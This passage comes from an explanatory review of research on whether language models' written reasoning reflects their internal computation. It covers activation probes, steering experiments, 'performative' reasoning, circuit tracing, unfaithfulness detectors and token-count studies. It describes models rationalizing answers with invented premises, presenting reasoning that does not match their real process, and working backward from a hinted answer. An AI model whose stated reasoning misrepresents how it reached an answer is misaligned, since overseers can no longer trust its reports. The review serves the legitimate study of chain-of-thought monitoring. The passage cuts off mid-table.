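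The tests become even less reliable when developers train models on them. *CRoS* (2026) describes models rewarded for changing their answers when someone truncates their reasoning. Truncation removes information as well as a possible cause of the answer, so a model can earn this reward by writing little useful information and partly guessing. Two such models explicitly derived the final answer in only 27% and 30% of their chains, compared with 74% under the paper's own method. Models rewarded for reacting to inserted errors corrected themselves less and explored fewer alternatives, because a model that never catches mistakes follows every inserted error and so earns the reward.

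## Reading the answer from internal activations before it is written

Editing a chain of thought can change how the model uses it, but researchers can read a model's activations without affecting its reasoning. If they can find the final answer there before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may only justify a choice the model has already made. Researchers can often find the answer this early on questions that take little working out, but much less often on questions that take several steps. It is harder to tell whether the model has settled on that answer or might still change it while reasoning.

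### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes on five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

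Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the final colon. They then let the model reason and noted its answer. After 500 training questions of one kind, they averaged the activations that had led to each answer and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between the activations at the colon and $w$. A high score predicts that the model will answer yes, whether or not yes is correct.

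They tested the probes on 500 other questions of each kind and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random question the model went on to answer with yes scores higher than a random one it answered with no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last two columns show how often a correct answer changed when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "..." or with reasoning that implied the opposite answer.

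| Task | AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Changed by "..." | Changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 75.2% | 87.0% | 6% | 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 78.4% | 88.6% | 10% | 36% |
| Social judgement | 0.998 | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0% | 14% |
| Sport | 0.961 | 79.6% | 87.0% | 10% | 42% |

Across the five models, the probes' AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social judgement, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%.

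On the anachronism task, reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by 12 points, which seems odd because the probe could already read the answer beforehand. Much of the gain may have come from the reasoning in the four worked examples in each prompt, which Cox and colleagues also removed for the test without reasoning. When they kept the examples intact and replaced only the model's own reasoning with dots, few answers changed.

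### A guess, a leaning or a commitment

An AUC can be near 1 even if the model has not yet committed to an answer. When quick guesses and careful reasoning are both usually right, one can predict the other without causing it. For example, one test sentence describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A reader's first impression of it would almost always match their considered verdict, even if they were willing to change their mind.

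The probe could be detecting an initial answer that the reasoning replaces, a tendency toward one answer that the reasoning can overturn, or a final answer that nothing in the reasoning will change. Only in the last case would the outcome be settled before the model began to write, which would rule out deliberation in the text.

The wrong-reasoning test helps show whether a model has committed to the answer a probe predicts. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5 to slightly edit a model's reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the probes predicted answers almost perfectly, 52% to 78% of answers changed, depending on the model. Answers the model had committed to would not change so easily. On social judgements, only 10% to 38% changed. A probe can therefore predict two answers equally well even when one is much easier to change.

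A low AUC shows that the answer was not yet in a form that a simple classifier could read, but it doesn't show that the model needed written steps to reach it. On logical deduction, Qwen kept 90% of its correct answers when dots replaced the reasoning, although the probe had often failed to find them at the colon. The model could apparently still solve many of the puzzles in the few forward passes before the answer.

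*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations late in the reasoning can contain information copied from the text already written. A match between a probe's result at the end and the stated reason is therefore not evidence that the reason was present at the start.

### Pushing the answer in the other direction

Steering tests whether the direction a probe has found affects the answer. At one layer, and at every token after the prompt, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream:

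$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards yes and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards no. If the model had guessed an answer and then ignored the guess, moving its activations along this direction should have little effect on its answer.

Steering flipped more than half of the answers, but this means little by itself, because a model damaged enough to answer at random would also flip about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the models equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. This flipped fewer answers in every case. The difference was largest for the two biggest models, because random pushes flipped few of their answers.

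GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning in responses that steering had made wrong. Some contained invented premises. A small Qwen model had originally answered no when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, but after steering it described this as commendable whistleblowing and answered yes. Other responses kept to true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. A Gemma model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that same statement implausible.

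In a random sample of 200 of these responses, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as having invented premises, 40 as having unsupported conclusions, and 108 as both false and illogical. Some of the 108 were close to gibberish. More than half of the sample therefore looks like damage from the steering rather than rationalization, and the share of such responses grew as the steering got stronger.

The method hardly worked on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. The probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on its reasoning tokens.

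### Choosing whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did find early decisions in reasoning models, but these were decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because its design, which sends each token through only some of its components, needs a different steering technique. That could also explain Cox and colleagues' null result.

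In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the AUC for reading the decision from activations just before the first reasoning token was above 0.9 on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at the end more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered each model on 100 examples in each direction. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions flipped:

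| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

In one example, the user says "play baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B noted that it had no way to play audio and told the user so. With steering, it went over the same facts, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and called the tool. The two language-model judges labeled the When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on a label in 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

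That share is less striking than it seems. In most of these cases, the tools could not do what the user wanted or the user had not given enough information, so the model could not justify a call without inventing something. When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B away from calls it should have made, it invented no facts on this benchmark and mostly repeated itself. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether the city needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and ended by asking the user for more details.

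Two patterns in the results suggest that the early signal is often a leaning rather than a final decision. Steering flipped far fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call when the model answered without reasoning, 18% and 29% compared with 49% and 62%. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, leaving it out should have made little difference, although the longer text also gave the steering more tokens to act on. For both models, on both benchmarks and in both directions, the model had also originally written more reasoning, on average, for the decisions that flipped than for those that held. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B had averaged 537 tokens for the tool calls it later dropped and 208 for those it kept. The decisions that flipped were probably less clear-cut to begin with.

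*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that simple probes can read the choice to call a tool across most layers and positions, and that steering can flip it. But *Why2Speak* found that, in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining, probes predicted the decision well only at the end of the reasoning. Their AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters, close to the 0.63 that a classifier got from the text alone, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. These probes had to distinguish decisions within one family of cases. Some When2Call prompts, however, offer no tools, so a probe there can sometimes predict the decision from the prompt without finding anything like a decision in the model.

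### Whether steering creates the rationalization

A steered model writes reasons for an answer that researchers imposed on it. This shows that the model can rationalize, but it may not do so without steering. Steering also acts on every token, while an unsteered model's early leaning toward an answer might fade as the reasoning goes on.

Kang and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. In their addition experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, they replaced a number in the model's activations, one layer at a time, instead of in the text. The model mostly used the false number when the change was between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept the original result when it was earlier or later. The researchers infer that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so a change made after the check goes undetected. Steering also usually enters partway through the network, so it may bypass checks that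 would stop the model from accepting the same bad step in writing.

Cox and colleagues also consider whether steering alters the reasoning, which then produces the answer. If so, the false premises would cause the answer rather than justify it after the fact. They argue against this by citing responses in which the answer changed but the reasoning did not, leaving true premises and a conclusion they didn't support. However, they had also steered the answer tokens, so steering could have changed the answer directly after leaving the reasoning intact. They acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off just before the answer.

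The invented premises fit the alternative quite well. When Cox and colleagues converted the probe directions into words, some gave general concepts such as "unlikely" and "impossible". A model pushed towards "unlikely" at every token might misremember a fact about a footballer and then reason correctly from that error.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) ran an experiment close to the one Cox and colleagues propose, steering models with directions for emotions such as fear while they made choices, including choices about risk. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning tokens had much the same effect as steering both the reasoning and the answer. Most of the influence in those tasks seems to have passed through the words of the reasoning or the activations stored with them.

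### Comparing the activations with the text

A probe applied before the reasoning starts gives only one reading. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to look for performative reasoning, text that reads as undecided although the model is already confident of its answer.

They stopped each chain of thought at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They used an attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on and combines their activations. They also forced the model to answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name any answer the reasoning had settled on. A probe that read only one token did little better than chance, since few tokens in a long chain of thought hold the answer. The early dip that Esakkiraja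 and colleagues saw may have the same cause, because their probes read one token at a time.

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate, the difference between how fast accuracy rises during the reasoning for the probe, or the forced answers, and how fast it rises for the text reader.

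| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answers and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is clearest in DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS still has a rate of 0.227 on the hard questions, about half its rate on MMLU, so harder questions don't remove the gap in every model.

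The rate compares slopes rather than levels, so it would be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the text reader by the same amount throughout, even though the text would not show everything the probe detected. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the written reasoning is a pretence. Boppana and colleagues told the text reader not to work out the answer itself, so it could answer only once the text indicated one. A careful student who is fairly sure of B but checks A, C and D before committing would also produce a gap.

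The paper's clearest example of performative reasoning is a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

How early a probe can predict the answer also depends on the model's size. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Accuracy started higher in the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which were much alike, and highest in the full model with 671 billion. A larger model has memorised more of the answers, so it can recall some that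 a smaller model has to work out.

### Backtracking and belief shifts

Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below that. In those responses, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in the others. If models wrote "wait" only for show, they would do it as often when confident as when unsure.

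The difference suggests that steps expressing second thoughts often reflect real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues go too far when they write in their summary that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, because second thoughts still appeared in one step in fifty when the probe found none.

It is less clear whether written reconsiderations come before or after jumps in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump as at other times, as would be expected if the model had changed its mind before writing about it. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the jump. The results also changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues used a different window or jump size. So a "wait" makes it more likely that a response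 contains a change of mind, but it doesn't show where the change happened.

One response shows a clear change of mind. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3, but the line uses Python 2 syntax. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 worked through the options. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Even when a probe is confident partway through a response, later text can therefore still change the model's answer.

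### Stopping early

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to save tokens. They stopped generation once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's answer instead of the model's. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, which use other thresholds, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% on GPQA-Diamond saved half. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

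Most of the text on the easy questions evidently did not change the result, but some of it prevented errors that early stopping let through. When the probe is 90% confident, its answer is wrong about one time in ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which answers will be wrong. The extra reasoning is like checking a sum that is probably right, which is sometimes worth doing.

### Working out the answer while writing

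A model can reach an answer and then write steps that lead to it (think-first mode), or work out each part as it writes (write-first mode). *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested which mode models use on multi-step arithmetic.

A typical problem states that A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The model copies the equations, then writes B = 5, A = 1 + 5, and A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 problems that shared no sums with the training problems.

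Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe found the value of B 50.5% of the time and the value of A only 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing, both figures rose above 97%. The other eight models tested followed the same pattern. On problems with three steps, the values became readable in the order the model needed them. A variable irrelevant to the question never became reliably readable.

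Each value became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text. The models thus started writing before they had solved the whole problem, but worked out each step just before writing it down, much as a person does on paper. The 50.5% for B also suggests that the model had begun some of the work on the easiest step while reading the question.

Kudo and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a different problem to see what the answer depended on. Replacing activations in the later written steps often produced the other problem's answer, while replacing them in the question had little effect. Each result depended mainly on the line just before it and on the last line that gave a value it needed.

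They conclude that the reasoning is faithful. The evidence is good for this task, because the timing and the swaps both match the text. But the prompt included three worked examples that showed the models exactly which steps to write, and all the numbers had one digit. Models that choose their own steps could more easily depart from them.

The study doesn't contradict the one by Cox and colleagues. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer many questions about sport from memory, and that the probes struggled on logical deduction, which requires working through steps. Models tend to use the think-first mode for recall and the write-first mode for multi-step work, as in DeepSeek-R1's results on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

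### Tracing a written calculation

Probes show that a value is present but not how the model got it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an output. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept such as "Texas". For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others to produce the output, then checked the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

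Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin", although the model never wrote "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers also traced three written calculations that all look like ordinary working to a reader. When a problem called for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote 0.8, and the graph showed it calculating that value. When a problem called for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote a value as though it had calculated it, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The third was the trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the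 cosine.

A model can work towards a known endpoint without being deceptive. When Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before it began the second line, and changing those features changed the line's last word. The model represented two candidate words and had not yet settled on one, which is closer to weighing alternatives than anything researchers have found in the activations over filler tokens.

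Lindsey and colleagues describe these three calculations as selected successes. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the replacement model only approximates the original model. The calculations prove that each kind of process occurs in one model, but they can't show how often.

### A detector built on internal readouts

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to score many texts automatically using the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens first estimates how a change at a middle layer would, on average, affect the last layer at the same token and later ones, and then converts the result into words.

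Wang and colleagues collected pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and looked for the words that best separated the two in each layer and each fifth of the text. On one set of texts, words about the material at hand, such as "text", "provided" and "assess", were more active for faithful reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, these words faded early and were replaced by words for explaining and reporting. A simple classifier then used these patterns to score new texts.

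Averaged over five datasets, the detector was right 74.9% of the time using Qwen3 and 73.7% using Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 50%. The best rival methods reached 65.5% and 64.4%. Small language models that read only the text did little better than guessing. The detector did best on texts written after a planted hint (85% and 88%) and worst on biomedical questions (64% and 62%).

However, the activations the detector reads often aren't those of the model that wrote the reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran finished texts from a range of models through Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and recorded the activations of those two networks. Llama 3.1 had written some of the texts, but the score for a text by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, can be based on the activations of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The detector may have learned how unfaithful reasoning tends to affect another network's activations,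 which would be useful for screening, but it can't show what Gemini computed.

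## Whether token counts track difficulty, accuracy or human thinking time

The number of reasoning tokens is easy to measure, so people often use it to judge how much a model has thought. The count includes whatever the model wrote after its answer had stopped changing, but it could still be a rough guide. A given model usually writes more on harder questions, and it tends to write more on questions that take people longer. But a longer answer to the same question is no more likely to be right than a shorter one, and is often less likely to be.

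### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks a model three questions 100 times each, then splits the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The figures are invented.

| Question | Shorter half: average tokens | Right | Longer half: average tokens | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 95% | 800 | 85% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 70% | 4,000 | 50% |
| Hard | 6,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 20% |

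The model averages 600 tokens on the easy question and 9,000 on the hard one, so length rises with difficulty. Among answers to the same question, however, the longer ones are less often correct. A hard question takes more steps, which lengthens all the answers to it, but the longest answers to any one question may be those where the model went wrong early and kept trying to recover.

We can't tell whether writing more helps or hurts by pooling all the answers and sorting them by length. Here pooled accuracy would fall from 95% for the shortest group to 20% for the longest, but much of that fall occurs because the longest answers all belong to the hard question. If the two percentages in each row were swapped, so that longer answers always did better, pooled accuracy would still fall, from 85% for the shortest group to 40% for the longest.

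### Harder questions draw more tokens

In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and settings on 200 questions in maths, coding and science. They measured a question's difficulty by how few models solved it. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as the pass rate fell. On questions that hardly any model solved, token use varied widely and was often very high.

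Not every model behaves like this. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 20,000 tokens on nearly every question but reached its token limit on the few hardest. Over most of the difficulty range, its token count would not indicate how hard a question was.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable:

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort | 82.5% | 83,585 |
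| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 67.5% | 26,178 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 116,200 |

DeepSeek's model used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and was almost equally accurate. Differences in how models divide text into tokens change the counts by at most about 10%, which is too little to explain the gap. But Du and colleagues chose the questions on which the models' response lengths differed most, so the gaps on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

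Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty better by using 21 kinds of logic puzzle that a program can generate at four levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average rose from 4,154 tokens to 10,180, 17,274 and 19,862, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.5%, 58.1% and 5.7%. The token count rose by only 15% between the last two levels, where accuracy fell most. The count seems to track difficulty best among puzzles that the model has some chance of solving.

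They also examined where the extra tokens went in puzzles that open models had solved. They turned each chain of thought into a graph showing which claims followed from which. Longer chains of thought contained more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). Length was almost unrelated to how directly the reasoning led to the solution (−0.05).

If token counts measured work, a model should use about as many tokens on two unrelated problems in one prompt as it does when asked them separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of maths problems. Most of the models wrote more on harder versions of a single task, but none came close to the expected total on the pairs. So even within one model, we can't assume that 2,000 tokens represent twice as much work as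 1,000.

### Familiar problems and complex problems

A model can produce more tokens for a question because the question takes more steps to solve or because it is unlike anything in the model's training. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes using a maze-solving model like those Valmeekam and colleagues trained on A* search traces. The number of operations A* needs to solve a maze exactly measures the maze's complexity, and the model's traces should be longer when A*'s are.

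The model's trace lengths roughly followed those of A* on new mazes from the generator used in training, but the correlation weakened or disappeared on mazes built in other ways. Valmeekam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.02 for unfamiliar mazes, which is indistinguishable from zero. Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls. It solved five, and on some of the easiest of these grids it generated tokens until it reached its limit of 32,000.

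They conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their evidence that length doesn't depend on computation is stronger than their evidence that it depends on distance. They compared types of maze but didn't measure each maze's distance from the training set, and lengths on unfamiliar mazes varied at random, so they didn't track distance there either. The model was also small, was trained on only one kind of maze, and failed on most of the empty grids. A language model trained on a vast range of text will be given fewer problems this unlike its training data.

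People also slow down on unfamiliar problems, so a count that reflects familiarity could still reflect difficulty for the model. But a reader can't tell from a count of 30,000 tokens whether the problem was intricate or just unfamiliar to the model.

### Comparing tokens with human response times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues made the best-known comparison of reasoning models with people in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave volunteers and models the same problems, of seven kinds. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens instead, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule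 from pairs of coloured grids, took the most of both.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlate with human times at 0.57 on average within a kind of problem and 0.97 across the seven kinds. The 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times among problems of the same kind. The 0.97 is less informative because it rests on only seven averages, and the tasks range from short sums to whole grids, which take people longer to look at and the model more words to describe.

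Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) criticized the study in the same journal, in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, down to no reasoning at all. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. They argue that if the correlation reflected humanlike reasoning, writing more should have improved accuracy. In their view, the models may instead have learned from training data in which harder problems come with longer solutions.

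Their experiment is good evidence about causal dependence on those tasks, but it doesn't show what the count measures. A model that can do a sum without writing may still write more for a harder sum, just as a person who can add 48 and 37 mentally may use more paper for it than for 4 + 3. Their other explanation, learned length, is harder to dismiss. Hu and Wang cite one result against it. Models trained to imitate the long reasoning of other models matched human times less well than those other models did (0.34 against 0.64). If copying the length of examples were enough, the gap should have been smaller, although different problems may also have been hard for the imitators.

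The two groups also disagree about simple arithmetic. Vankov and colleagues found that, across 12 sums, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones. Hu and Wang tested two models on 168 problems and compared easier and harder versions, such as those with and without carrying. The harder version drew more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern. This would be hard to explain if the model just wrote more for anything that looked hard.

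Hu and Wang report, as their main result, that the match with human times stays the same whether the model's effort setting is low, medium or high. This result is weaker because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, especially on arithmetic, so there was little reason to expect the match to change.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested problems whose form gives no hint of their difficulty. Each of 160 items gives the start and end of a story and two possible explanations. One story starts with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. After Arthur corrected for item length, the correlation between the number of tokens a model used and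 the time 120 people took ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) could be due to chance. The correlation may therefore not require training to reason at length.

The correlation between token counts and human thinking times also doesn't appear everywhere. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 made-up words and found no general link between the two, though o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content-moderation dilemmas, points out that systems with different internal workings can spend effort in similar ways if each adapts to the same task. De Varda and colleagues likewise defend the correlation as describing how effort is distributed across problems, without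 claiming that the underlying process is the same.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed some of the same data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and found a difference between people and models that such correlations do not show. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people had apparently given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of only 16 changes to the grid, against 79 for the slowest quarter.

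In the model half of this comparison, each model tried each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same problem. If a puzzle is especially hard for one model, that model will probably both write more and fail. The pattern was also less clear on a relational reasoning task, where each model made only five to eight errors. Comparing repeated answers from a single model is a better test.

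### Longer answers to the same question

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 25 answers to each question in three maths competitions and GPQA-Diamond, using eight models and settings. For each of the 32 combinations of model and test, they sorted the answers into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy. The correlation averaged −0.59.

That figure may overstate how much length hurts accuracy. Chen and colleagues apparently sorted the sampled answers by length without first separating them by question. If so, the longest group contains more answers to hard questions, as in the invented example. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by sampling 48 answers to each question and taking a majority vote among the longest 24, the shortest 24 or all 48. The table shows the percentage of questions each vote got right.

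| Model and test | Longest 24 | Shortest 24 | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 92.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.2 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
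| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.7 | 68.2 | 67.8 |

The shorter answers did better every time, but usually by less than five points. The effect is in the same direction as the −0.59, but much smaller than that number implies.

Longer answers are sometimes more accurate. With GPT-OSS-120B on low effort, this was true on three of the four tests (correlations of 0.50 to 0.87), but on medium and high effort, longer answers were less accurate on all four. Chen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers with related findings. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy first rises with length, then falls as errors accumulate. Gema and colleagues found tasks with inverse scaling, where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, particularly when something in the task distracts the model.

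Raising a model's effort setting can make it write more and raise its average accuracy, even if its longest answers at any one setting are its least accurate. In OckBench, raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from medium to the highest increased its accuracy from 86% to 90% and made it write nearly three times as much.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" in 6,023 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wrong answers contained twice as many as right ones. Hard questions produce both more errors and longer answers, which have more room for such words, so the raw count proves little. Wang partly addressed this by adjusting for length, problem and model, and still found more of this hedging in failed texts on ARC puzzles.

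Ding and colleagues then made the model much less likely to produce these words. On a standard set of maths problems, it used about 1,000 fewer tokens per answer and its accuracy hardly changed at any level of difficulty, so most of the second thoughts were evidently unnecessary there. The small model also had an output limit, and answers that reached it counted as wrong however promising they were. This explains some of the link between length and failure.

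### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the token count with the deep-thinking ratio, the share of generated tokens whose prediction settles only in the last layers. They reason that the network does less to a token it predicts early than to one whose prediction is still changing near the final layers.

To calculate the ratio, they apply the logit lens to each layer. Call the resulting probabilities $p_{t,l}$ for token $t$ and layer $l$, and call the last layer $L$. They measure how far each layer is from the last one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

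$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the two layers agree completely and 1 if they give probability to entirely different tokens. Suppose the last layer is certain that the next token is "408". A layer that gives "408" a probability of 50% has a divergence of 0.31 from the last layer, and one that gives it 30% has 0.49.

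The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. A token counts as deep-thinking if its settling depth falls in roughly the last 15% of the layers, starting from layer $\lceil 0.85L\rceil$. The ratio for an answer of $T$ tokens is then

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } c_t \geq \lceil 0.85L\rceil}{T}$$

In this invented example, a model with eight layers writes "The total is 408." The last 15% of the layers begins at layer 7, because 0.85 × 8 is 6.8. Columns 1 to 8 show the divergence at each layer.

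| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
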